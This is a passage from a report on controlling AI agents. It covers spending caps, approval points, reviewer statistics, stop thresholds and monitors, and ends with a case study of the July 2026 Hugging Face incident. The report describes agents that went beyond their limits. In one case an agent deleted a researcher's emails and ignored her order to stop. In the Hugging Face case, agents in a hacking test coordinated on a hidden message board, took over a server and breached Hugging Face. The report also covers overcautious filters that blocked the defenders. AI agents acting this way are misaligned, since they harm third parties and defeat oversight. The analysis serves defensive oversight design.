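Knight was already subject to a rule intended to prevent this. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. It requires brokers with direct access to the markets to have controls that block orders exceeding preset credit or capital thresholds, added up for each customer and for the firm as a whole. The controls must also block orders that exceed set limits on price or size, or that look like duplicates. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

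The firm-wide threshold serves the same purpose as the wholesaler's shared cap. But the rule didn't protect Knight, which had assessed its controls and concluded that they were adequate. Its reviewers mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without asking what would happen if the router failed. A regulator reviewing limits on AI agents would learn more by sending a test payment above the limit and seeing whether the gateway blocks it.

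Article 12 of the European Union's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 also requires firms that use trading algorithms to have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel immediately any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue to which they are connected. Firms must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order. Cancellation can stop orders that a cap has let through but that have not yet been executed. It would have been of limited help to Knight, because so many of its orders led to trades almost immediately.

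Exchanges can also halt a whole market. In the United States, trading in shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%, though neither halt applies late in the day. A 20% fall closes the market until the next day. The 7% halt occurred on four days in March 2020. A working group of exchanges and market firms studied those days and reported in 2021 that the halts seemed to have calmed the market without causing harm. However, the exchanges were judging their own system, and nobody could observe how the market would have behaved on those days without a halt.

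During the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, an automatic control at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in a major futures contract for five seconds. The pause seems to have helped. A joint report by the SEC and the US futures regulator found that selling pressure eased during the pause and prices then began to recover. This evidence for automatic halts is encouraging, but it comes from a single event.

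People who expect a halt can also hurry to act before it. Subrahmanyam (1994) showed in a theoretical model that traders who fear being shut out may trade earlier, which pushes prices towards the level that triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. Goldstein and Kavajecz (2004) found that traders on the New York Stock Exchange sped up their trading before a market-wide halt in October 1997. In January 2016, China introduced halts triggered by price falls of 5% and 7%, and suspended them after they had closed the market early on two of the first four trading days. On the second of those days, prices reached the 7% limit within minutes of trading resuming after the 5% halt.

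It is uncertain whether AI agents would behave similarly, but their operators might. An employee with a backlog of invoices and ten minutes left on the lease has a reason to rush them through. A rate cap that stays in force until the lease ends limits how much anyone can rush, which is a good reason to use the two together.

### What the NCSC and the platforms recommend

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC published its interim advice on August 20, 2026, and intended to replace it with formal guidance. The agency tells organisations to decide first how much autonomy an agent needs. It then recommends giving each agent its own identity, only the permissions its task requires, and credentials with the shortest workable lifetime. According to Turner, the agency also suggests having a separate program, called a proxy, add the credentials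 to each request. The wholesaler's agent could then request a payment without holding the bank password.

The NCSC's default for network access is to block every connection except those on an approved list. It describes four levels of access, from unrestricted to a setup with no outside connection, in which the model runs on the organisation's own machines. The wholesaler would need a level in between, since its agent has to reach the mail server and the bank. The NCSC also suggests running early experiments during office hours, when more people are available to watch, and extending them to nights and weekends only after the controls have proved effective.

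Some agent platforms already provide some of these limits. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has no network access by default and can edit files only in its current workspace. Defaults matter because a busy customer may never change them. Google Cloud ties an agent's identity to the environment where it runs, so its credentials do not work elsewhere. Amazon's cloud service can enforce an agent's permissions through the same system it uses to control other access. These controls mainly determine what an agent can reach, so the wholesaler still has to choose its own spending caps and lease lengths and make sure the caps cover the whole fleet.

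### The pressure to loosen limits

People are tempted to loosen strict limits because the limits get in the way every day, while the failure they guard against may never happen. Under a shared cap of $20,000 an hour, each of the wholesaler's hundred agents can pay out only $200 an hour on average. At the end of the month, a manager might raise the cap to $500,000 to clear the backlog and forget to lower it. People are also tempted to grant permissions too freely. Huawei Cloud, in advice cited by Bengio and colleagues, warns users of one popular agent "not to grant permissions with a single click to save time".

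Caution can also create risks. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, warns that defenders may struggle to keep up with AI-enabled attacks because they cannot risk breaking the systems they protect. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that advice would probably rule out the wholesaler's payment agent.

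Basing limits on past records can reduce the pressure. If the wholesaler has never paid more than $150,000 in an hour, a shared cap of $180,000 would rarely interrupt normal work, although it would leave far more money at risk than a cap of $20,000. A month-end increase can have an expiry date, so that the old limit returns even if nobody remembers to restore it. Matching permissions to the current task also helps, since the agent then has bank access only while it needs it.

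Bengio and colleagues recommend relaxing approval requirements as agents prove reliable. Amazon's version also automatically reduces an agent's autonomy when the system detects a security problem. But a good record provides little evidence about rare faults, as the earlier arithmetic on sampling showed. Chismon suggests automating the lowest-risk actions first, though he says that proving an action is low-risk needs more research.

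The wholesaler can learn from past records how much money the agents need to move, but not how large a loss it can survive. If its busiest hour requires $150,000 and it can afford to lose only $50,000, no single cap will both allow all the payments and keep the loss within $50,000. The gateway could let payments through automatically until the total reaches $50,000 and send the rest to a clerk for approval.

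## Veto points: where a person or a check can refuse

A clerk who must approve payments above a set amount is a veto point, because no money leaves until she agrees. A fixed limit applies the same rule to every invoice, whereas a clerk may notice a misspelt supplier name. But this check works only if she is at her desk, reads each invoice and is willing to refuse.

A person's refusal, like a spending limit, needs something outside the model to enforce it, such as a payment gateway. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to.

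### One task, four places to refuse

Suppose the wholesaler asks its agent to clear 300 overdue invoices. Someone can refuse the plan, a single step or the finished batch of payments. Someone also had to approve this version of the model before the agent could use it.

| What needs approval | What the reviewer sees | During the wait | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan | Intended steps, suppliers and sums | Nothing has started | The work does not begin |
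| A single action | One request, such as a change to a supplier's record | The run pauses, perhaps with its logins live | The run stays paused or ends |
| Payment or publication | The finished batch | The agent can work on other invoices | Held payments stay, timed ones go out |
| A new model version | Test results | The old version stays in use | The developer can release it unless a rule requires approval |

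Refusing a plan takes little effort because there is nothing to undo. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its requests to carry out a single action. Some who rejected a plan probably just wanted a better one. A plan is also only a forecast. If invoice 212 turns out to have new bank details, the clerk who approved the plan will not have considered whether they are genuine, so the harness needs a rule that sends such surprises back to her.

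How well a person can judge a single action depends a lot on what the screen shows. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares products that display the raw command, add an explanation of the risk, or show a file before and after the change. Raw commands are little use to people who cannot read them, and even experts may struggle. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents and users' files, identifies 31 in which the approval prompt did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a person who approves a short command that runs a script also approves whatever is in the script. The wholesaler's clerk would learn little from "update supplier record 4471", so she needs to see the old account number next to the new one.

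When a person approves a payment, her approval should cover only the payment she saw. The gateway can record the payee, account and amount, and block the payment if any of them changes before it goes out. If the run has to wait overnight for her approval, its bank login should expire in the meantime.

At this stage, an action usually does not go ahead unless a person or a check approves it. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code's automated reviewer hands over to the user after refusing three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and the program ends if no user is present. Yan built permission software that asks the user whenever no rule matches or its classifier (the model that sorts actions by their consequences) fails.

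The queue releases payments at five o'clock unless the clerk cancels them, so if she is ill, all 300 go out. If the queue instead held payments until she approved them, 300 suppliers would go unpaid. The wholesaler could use both rules, releasing payments to regular suppliers at five unless she cancels them, and holding any payment to a new supplier or a changed account until she approves it. If every payment is held, and the agents queue 100 an hour when she can properly check only 60, she is 320 behind after eight hours, and the quickest way to catch up is to approve them unread.

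The people who approve a new model version have the hardest job, since they must judge from test results how it will behave in work nobody has yet given it. They lose little by waiting while the old version works well. The US government has no general veto at this stage. Perez notes that the June 2026 executive order on AI expressly does not authorise compulsory approval before release, though OpenAI did delay GPT-5.6 at the government's request, under protest. The return of Claude Fable 5 after its withdrawal was closer to an approval process, because Anthropic first trained a new safeguard against the weakness the government had cited. The wholesaler has its own veto only if it can choose when to change versions, since automatic updates take effect without its approval.

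### One can stop, several must agree to restart

Many designs let any one party stop a system but require several to agree before it continues or restarts, because an unnecessary stop usually only causes a delay, while failing to stop when needed may cause permanent harm.

Suppose five reviewers examine each run independently. Each catches a danger 70% of the time and wrongly objects to 2% of harmless runs. If one objection stops the run, a danger gets through only when all five miss it, which has probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, so they catch 99.8% of dangers. A harmless run continues only if nobody objects, which has probability 0.98⁵, or 90.4%, so they stop 9.6% of harmless runs. If three of the five must object, they catch 84% of dangers and stop fewer than one harmless run in 10,000. If all five must object, they catch only 17% of dangers.

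Most of the benefit comes from the first few reviewers. When any one reviewer can stop a run, two of them catch 91% of dangers and stop 4% of harmless runs. Going from four reviewers to five catches only another 0.6% of dangers and stops nearly 2% more of the harmless runs.

The rule for restarting matters just as much. Suppose any of the five reviewers can stop a run and three must agree to restart it. If they learn nothing new during the pause, the outcome is the same as under majority rule, because when only two reviewers notice a danger and stop the run, the other three vote to restart it. Making it easier to stop a run than to restart it helps only if the reviewers use the pause to investigate. If a closer look raises each reviewer's catch rate to 90%, independently of the first look, about 99% of dangerous runs stay stopped and nearly all the harmless ones restart. Requiring all five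 to agree would keep more dangerous runs stopped, but about one in ten wrongly stopped runs would also stay stopped.

These figures depend heavily on the reviewers being independent. Suppose one danger in five looks harmless to every reviewer, and each reviewer catches 87.5% of the remaining dangers. Each still catches 70% overall, so no reviewer's individual record changes.

| Rule for stopping | Harmless runs stopped | Dangers caught by independent reviewers | Dangers caught when all five miss the same fifth |
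|---|---|---|---|
| Any one objects | 9.6% | 99.8% | 80% |
| Three of five object | Under 0.01% | 84% | 79% |
| All five object | Almost none | 17% | 41% |

When any one reviewer can stop the run, the share of dangers that get through rises from about 1 in 400 to 1 in 5, and adding more reviewers with the same blind spot cannot bring it below 1 in 5. Requiring all five to object catches more dangers than before, because the reviewers now agree more often, but it still catches the fewest of any rule. In the extreme case, five copies of one model that always give the same answer catch 70% of dangers under any rule, the same as a single reviewer.

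Figures published by Anthropic show how often a person and an automated reviewer miss the same dangerous command. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), and an automated reviewer blocked 937 (89%). The testers refused six of the 116 that the reviewer allowed. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the reviewer's, they would have refused about 16. Together, the two would have caught 89.6%, barely more than the reviewer alone.

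### Tsebelis on systems with many vetoes

In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, the political scientist George Tsebelis (2000) defines veto players as individual or collective decision-makers whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. A new US law ordinarily needs the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president. In his theory, policy becomes harder to change as veto players become more numerous or their views move further apart. He gives the European Union as an example of change becoming easier. Its member governments each had a veto when they decided by unanimity. After they agreed in 1987 to use qualified majorities, they passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market within five years.

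Vetoes protect whatever happens when people fail to agree. Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, observes that this "default outcome" is usually the status quo. Engineers who build an approval system, however, can choose it. If a payment needs the consent of a clerk, a manager and an auditor, any of them can block it. But if all three must agree before the agents are halted, any of them can keep the agents running. Requiring unanimous agreement to halt may look just as careful on an organisation chart, but it is the rule that caught 17% of dangers.

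A further veto can also be redundant. Tsebelis uses the term absorption for cases where a veto player's preferences lie between those of the others, so that player accepts any change they all accept. A French president from the same party as the parliamentary majority is one example. A second model that blocks only what the first already blocks is also redundant, although it still adds delay and cost.

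Tsebelis also argues that players who make take-it-or-leave-it proposals, whom he calls agenda setters, have considerable control over the result. An agent that drafts the plan has this kind of control, because the clerk can reject the plan but may never see a better one. She has more influence if the agent offers alternatives. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code's most common reason for stopping by itself was to let the user choose between approaches, which accounted for 35% of the cases sampled.

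When vetoes make change impossible, Tsebelis expects judges and officials to make policy themselves. Staff who need three slow signatures may likewise get around them by paying suppliers from another account. The comparison is limited because his veto players want different things, while the wholesaler's reviewers all want to avoid bad payments and differ mainly in what they notice.

### Vetoes that people do not use

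It may be optimistic to assume that a reviewer will catch 70% of dangers. Airline pilots are trained, follow written rules and have lives at stake, yet they rarely use one of their most important vetoes. If an aircraft is too fast, too high or otherwise unstable on its final approach, airline policy requires the crew to abandon the landing and climb away for another attempt, which is called a go-around. In *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a report for the Flight Safety Foundation, Blajev and Curtis (2017) put compliance at about 3%. Roughly 4% of approaches are unstable, so out of 100,000 approaches, about 4,000 should end in a go-around, but only 120 do.

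The project drew on a survey of 2,340 pilots and a much smaller one of managers. Pilots did not find the criteria realistic, managers were largely disengaged from the problem, and landing anyway had become the norm. Some of those landings may have been reasonable, because go-arounds carry their own risks, and crews reported a potentially hazardous outcome in one in ten go-arounds. Blajev and Curtis acknowledge that the existing guidance may call for go-arounds when the danger is very low. People tend to ignore a veto, even when it matters, if the rules require them to use it too often.

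Governments have relied on human vetoes with little evidence that they work. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) reviewed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, fourteen stressed human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. He concluded that people cannot reliably do what the policies require, and that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable while shifting blame onto front-line staff.

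Part of the explanation is automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system and look less carefully. Psychologists distinguish errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system raised no alert, from errors of commission, in which they follow its advice despite evidence against it. Green cites a study in which London police judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. People can also err by overruling the system. American judges often overrule risk scores that recommend release, and detain more people as a result. However, staff at a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

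Green's evidence is mostly about people who receive predictions, such as a risk score for a defendant. A clerk supervising agents faces many more decisions, each with less at stake. The August figures from Claude Code are closer to her situation, but the 97% approval rate on single actions does not prove carelessness, because most of the requests were presumably harmless. The planted commands are better evidence. Testers refused about 17% of them early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But they were working in a test environment, with no code of their own to lose. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was making its automated reviewer the default.

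Many users stop requiring approval. In the analysis of 290 reports about agents and files, 80 involved people who had let the agent act without asking. Anthropic found in February 2026 that new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of the agent's turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that they had moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed. That may well suit code that they can restore afterwards, but it suits a bank transfer much less, because the money may be gone by the time someone interrupts.

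### Making refusals count

Asking for approval less often can reduce fatigue. Anthropic reports that automatic approval inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where an agent can do little damage, cut the number of prompts by 84%. But preventing fatigue would not be enough, because even the testers who had seen few prompts refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands.

Grouping actions by reversibility helps people focus on the ones that matter most. In a sample of almost a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic used its own model to make these judgements, and nearly half of the actions came from software engineering, so a payment agent's share is probably higher. At 0.8%, ten agents together taking 60 actions a minute would produce about 29 irreversible actions an hour, few enough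 for one clerk to spend two minutes on each. A thousand agents working at the same rate would produce 2,880 an hour and need 96 clerks.

Standing rules can reduce the number of approval prompts without improving protection. In an experiment by Yan, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, another relied on an automated reviewer, and a third set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the share of unrequested actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower with rules than with individual approval, and 14.5 points lower than with the automated reviewer.

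The rules were rarely at fault. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through, people had approved 133 when asked. A "never" rule for changes to suppliers' bank details would have blocked those changes without relying on a tired clerk to refuse them.

Automated first review has the most encouraging results so far, although most of them come from a company that sells such a system. In the version Anthropic described, Claude Code lets the agent read files freely and edit those in the current project, where users can review the changes. A classifier checks most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests. Its fast first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower second check of the flagged actions reduced that to 0.4%. The full process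 still missed 17% of the dangerous actions in a set of 52 real cases, which is too few for a precise estimate.

When the classifier blocks an action, it returns a reason, and the agent usually finds another way to do the work, so a mistaken block causes little disruption. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) proposes an approval system for coding agents that also undoes the effects of a blocked command. This would work for files, but a bank transfer needs a decision before the money is sent.

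Some evidence also comes from ordinary use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so part of the difference may reflect which users chose each one. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

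In aviation, Blajev and Curtis recommend automated alerts during unstable approaches, which they think could be the single most effective improvement. They also want airlines to set compliance targets and follow up every unstable landing without punishing the crew. The project's reviewers wanted a trial before the Foundation formally changed its guidelines. Like a flight crew, a clerk needs assurance that nobody will blame her for a false stop made in good faith.

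Planted test cases can show whether a veto works. The wholesaler could add invoices with altered bank details to the clerk's queue and have the gateway block them even if she approves them. Giving the same invoices to the automated reviewer would also show whether it misses the same ones as the clerk. Anthropic's experiment used planted cases to measure the catch rate, which a 97% approval rate could not show. It did not test whether people become more careful when they expect planted cases.

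Green would require such evidence, followed by public review and approval, before a government agency could rely on human oversight. But a small test gives only a rough estimate. If the clerk catches 14 of 20 altered invoices, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%.

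## Deciding when to stop: signals, thresholds and false alarms

Work pauses at a veto point until someone responds, but interrupting a run already under way requires someone to notice that something may be wrong and decide whether it justifies stopping the run. Either step can fail.

### Kinds of trigger

The simplest trigger is a numerical limit, such as a cap of ten payments an hour. It needs no interpretation, but it misses any harm that stays below the limit.

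Recognising an action outside the assigned task takes more judgement. An agent that pays invoices would not normally need to open the payroll folder, but it might if a supplier used to be an employee. The check also needs a task description precise enough to compare the action with.

Some faults are visible only across a whole fleet of agents. If two hundred agents each pay $90 to the same new supplier, each payment looks trivial, but the total is $18,000. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* makes a similar point about the attack on Hugging Face, where testing agents one at a time could not have revealed what hundreds did together.

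An outside complaint, such as one from a supplier who received the same payment twice, usually arrives after the harm is done. But it doesn't depend on the operator's own monitoring, and an agent that has corrupted the operator's records cannot easily suppress it.

Slow drift is the hardest to catch, because no single step looks wrong. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) describes how a constraint can weaken without disappearing as agents hand work to one another over a long run. For example, an instruction not to delete anything outside one folder can become "clean up irrelevant files", or permission to inspect a system's settings can become permission to edit them.

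*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "safety drift" for a different failure. An agent says it won't carry out a harmful request, but the harness doesn't treat the refusal as final, and the agent begins the work some steps later. It is easy to decide when to stop in this case, because the harness can end the run when the agent refuses.

### The cost threshold

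Suppose a payment company runs agents like the wholesaler's for thousands of clients. Stopping a run costs C in delayed payments and staff time, whether or not the run was dangerous. Letting a dangerous run continue costs L. If the probability of danger is p, continuing costs p × L on average, so the company should stop when

p × L > C, or equivalently p > C / L

If C is $10,000 and L is $1 million, the threshold is 1%. The company should therefore stop a run with even a 3% chance of being harmful, because continuing would cost $30,000 on average and stopping would cost $10,000.

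The rule assumes that a stop prevents the whole loss. If in-flight actions are already moving half the money to the bank, a stop saves only $500,000 and the threshold rises to 2%. Evidence strong enough to justify a stop early in a run may therefore be too weak later, when less remains to save.

### Why most alarms are false

To use the rule, the company needs to know how likely danger is after an alarm. Suppose one run in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches 95% of the dangerous runs and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million runs:

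- 100 are dangerous, and the monitor flags 95 of them.
- 999,900 are harmless, and the monitor flags about 9,999 of them.

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, or about 0.94%. This is just under the 1% threshold, so a full halt on every alarm would cost slightly more than ignoring them all, even though the monitor seems excellent.

Catching every dangerous run would raise the figure only to 0.99%, still below the threshold. Halving the share of harmless runs that the monitor flags would raise it to about 1.9%. When danger is rare, the company gains more from reducing false alarms than from catching more dangerous runs.

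The company can also pause a flagged run and check it again. Suppose the pause and second check cost $200, and the check confirms 90% of the dangerous runs that reach it and 5% of the harmless ones. It then confirms about 86 dangerous runs and 500 harmless ones, so nearly 15% of confirmed runs are dangerous, which easily justifies a halt.

| Response to alarms | Cost of pauses and halts | Losses from dangerous runs | Total per million runs |
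|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | None | $100 million | $100 million |
| Halt every flagged run | $100.9 million | $5 million | $105.9 million |
| Pause, check, halt if confirmed | $7.9 million | $14.5 million | $22.4 million |

The second check will probably be less accurate than this, because whatever made a harmless run look suspicious to the monitor may also mislead the person checking it. But even if the check wrongly confirmed the alarm for half of the harmless runs, the total would be about $67 million, well below the cost of the other two policies. The figures also depend on a paused agent doing no harm while it waits, so the pause should suspend its bank login.

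The least reliable number is the estimate that one run in 10,000 is dangerous. Nobody can measure such a rate before many runs have gone wrong, and the choice between halting flagged runs and ignoring the alarms depends on it. If one run in 5,000 were dangerous, about 1.9% of alarms would be correct, and halting every flagged run would be better than ignoring the alarms. Pausing is the cheapest of the three policies at either rate, which is a good reason to prefer it when the company is unsure of the rate.

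### Steps short of a halt

The company can also take a milder step for the rest of the run. The invented figures below show how to choose one. Each step costs more than the one before it and prevents more of the $1 million loss.

| Response | Cost | Share of loss prevented | Cheapest when the chance of danger is |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | Below 0.04% |
| Throttling | $200 | Half | 0.04% to 0.45% |
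| Withdrawing the bank login | $2,000 | 90% | 0.45% to 8% |
| Halting | $10,000 | All | Above 8% |

When withdrawing the login is also an option, halting is justified only if the probability of harm is at least 8%, compared with 1% when the only choice was to halt or carry on. Withdrawing the login prevents 90% of the loss, so halting costs another $8,000 to prevent the remaining $100,000 (8,000 / 100,000 = 8%).

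If nobody is free to do the second check, the company should withdraw the login after an alarm, since a 0.94% chance of danger falls in that range. If the check confirms the alarm, the company should halt the run. A run that the check clears still has about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, ten times the rate before the alarm, so it is worth throttling until it finishes.

Redirecting an agent is another mild response. According to the Finnish technology news site ETN, the security company Check Point argues that a kill switch should be the last resort. The company wants an immediate automatic stop if an attacker has hijacked an agent, but it considers overeager agents a much more common problem. For example, an agent might meet an obstacle and use a tool it shouldn't. In these cases, Check Point recommends blocking the action and offering the agent a safe alternative.

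In Check Point's experiments, this approach prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and the agents finished their tasks almost as often as with no security. Check Point sells security products, and these were research experiments, not tests of a product in use. Its distinction between hijacked and merely overeager agents may also be hard to draw from one suspicious action. Its warning about false stops is more convincing, because people who lose useful work to an oversensitive control will look for ways around it.

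Another vendor doubts that stopping is the hard part. Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga said of a competitor's new kill switch that "a brake doesn't tell you when to press it" (Cybernews, *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*).

### Predicting a violation from earlier steps

Detecting slow drift requires a monitor that considers the whole run, like the one Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) built in *SafetyDrift*. In their example, an agent has to summarise customer feedback for a team. It searches the customer records, reads emails containing personal details, saves them to a file and emails the team a summary with the raw data included. A check on each step might approve all four, although together they leak private data.

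After every step, the monitor records the most sensitive data the agent has seen, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions are reversible. Twelve rules turn these three facts into one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. Dhodapkar and Pishori used 285 recorded runs to estimate how often agents move from one level to another. An agent at the mild level has a 74% chance of staying there at the next step, a 13% chance of moving to elevated and a 13% chance of moving straight to violated.

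Applying these probabilities repeatedly gives the chance of a violation within the next few steps. From the mild level, the chance within five steps averages 46%, but it is 85% for research and communication tasks and below 5% at any level for system administration and debugging. The monitor therefore uses separate probabilities for each type of task and intervenes when the chance of a violation passes a threshold. Dhodapkar and Pishori call this threshold a policy decision and suggest a lower one for a medical agent than for a coding assistant.

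In 72 test runs, the monitor flagged 94.7% of violations (36 of 38), on average 3.7 steps in advance, and wrongly flagged 11.8% of harmless runs (4 of 34). A language model that judged each step separately caught 53% of violations and wrongly flagged 38% of harmless runs. Showing the model the three most recent actions raised these rates to 58% and 47%.

These results come from simulated tasks and mainly from one model, Claude Sonnet. The monitor records which tools an agent uses but not what it writes. If an agent reads private data, removes the names properly and emails the result, the study may still count this as a violation.

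The counts by task type raise a more serious doubt. All 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs ended in violations, compared with 6 of the 157 others. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run, whatever the agent did, would have caught 97% of the violations and wrongly flagged 12% of the harmless runs. The monitor did about as well, so its headline figures are weak evidence that following an agent's steps improves on knowing only its task.

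Most alarms were correct because more than half of the test runs were violations. If only one run in 10,000 were dangerous, the same rates would produce about 118,000 false alarms in a million runs, and only about 0.08% of alarms would be correct. Under the payment company's table, that would justify throttling but nothing stronger. For an agent that takes six actions a minute, 3.7 steps take about 37 seconds, which is long enough for an automatic pause but not for a person to investigate.

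### The Hugging Face incident

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of their hacking skills, in a closed environment with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI published a detailed technical report on August 26. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, published another detailed account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

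OpenAI's report describes several signals before and after the attack:

| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | Staff saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw forbidden internet access | Agents went on using the board |
| June 27 | An alert about probing of the internal network, which staff linked to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
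| July 5 | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of a shared server | OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed hacking tests on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced an intrusion by an unknown attacker | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual account activity | Staff began stopping the test runs about five and a half hours later |

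OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

The June 27 alert is the most instructive because the monitoring worked. Staff investigated, found the right test and knew about the message board, but still let the run continue. OpenAI does not explain why they advised this. The decision may have been difficult because these agents were supposed to attack software, so signs of an attack were partly expected. Knowledge was also scattered, and OpenAI says that on July 5 and 6 the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages.

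Those messages would have made an unusually good trigger. The agents were meant to work in isolation, so no messages between them were expected, and a monitor counting messages would have had few false alarms. Wijk and colleagues found that the main message board began on the evening of July 8, and that 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages within three hours. The first successful breach of Hugging Face came about two days later. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in total, and about 700 joined the attack.

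Hugging Face was the first to recognise the attack as an intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that its monitoring system used language models to sort security alerts, and that the combination of several signals exposed the attack. The company shut the agents out on July 13. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts their first action at 02:28 UTC on July 9 and their last at 14:14 UTC on July 13, so the intrusion lasted about four and a half days.

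Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents, including the main coordinators, had already stopped before the shutdown, all at around 01:30 on July 12. They could not establish why, but thought an outside process had probably ended the runs. Hugging Face therefore stopped only what remained of the attack, and much of the rest may have ended by chance.

A false stop then hindered the defenders. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. The company had to use a model on its own machines instead.

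OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on July 20, seven days after Hugging Face shut the agents out. Perez's figure of four days counts from Hugging Face's announcement. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Without that exchange, the two companies might have gone on investigating the same incident separately.

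OpenAI has since adopted a stricter rule that staff should pause an activity if they receive a severe alert and cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is false. On July 19, the alert came at 12:03 UTC. Agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets belonging to OpenAI at 14:43, and staff began stopping the runs at 17:37. A pause by 12:33 might have prevented the agents from reading those secrets.

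The rule suits tests well because pausing one causes little disruption and keeps no customer waiting. It might also have changed the outcome in June if staff had applied it strictly. The June 27 alert was genuine, and staff had judged the activity tolerable rather than shown that the alert was false.

OpenAI also states that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it in hindsight about a known attack. Its report does not give the monitor's false alarm rate, which matters because a monitor that raised the alarm on every hacking test would have caught this one too.

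OpenAI detected another incident even later. In June 2026, its agents accessed a portal for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, but the company learned of it only in August. A threshold cannot trigger a timely stop if the signal arrives more than a month late.

### Who judges the trigger

In most of these cases, the company running the agents also judged the evidence against them. Even an honest operator may set the threshold too high because others bear part of the loss, which is also why Catalini and colleagues expect firms to skip verification. Suppose that $800,000 of the payment company's $1 million loss would fall on suppliers and banks. The company's own loss would be $200,000, so its threshold would be $10,000 divided by $200,000, or 5%. It would let a run with a 3% chance of danger continue, although stopping would cost everyone less in total.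 Lost sales raise the threshold further. In the July attack, much of the harm fell on Hugging Face, which had no say in whether OpenAI's tests continued.

Making the operator pay for the harm it causes others would bring its threshold closer to 1%, but only if someone can trace the harm to the operator. Hugging Face could not trace the harm by itself.

Outside evaluators have no revenue at stake and could see evidence that the operator would prefer to overlook. Amodei's September proposal would place them inside AI companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has committed his company to this. Perez wants the law to guarantee evaluators and regulators access to the evidence that a stop depends on. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports a related proposal that companies systematically log such incidents and let independent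 researchers investigate the worst ones or review the company's investigation.

METR and Redwood's investigation shows the value and limits of outside investigators. They established the scale of the collaboration and the agents' reasons for joining the attack. But they began work at OpenAI on July 29, more than two weeks after the attack ended. OpenAI defined the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. Its safeguards and its own investigation were outside their remit, so they reached no verdict on the missed alerts. They also acknowledged that their concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators had affected some judgement calls, though they stood by their conclusions.

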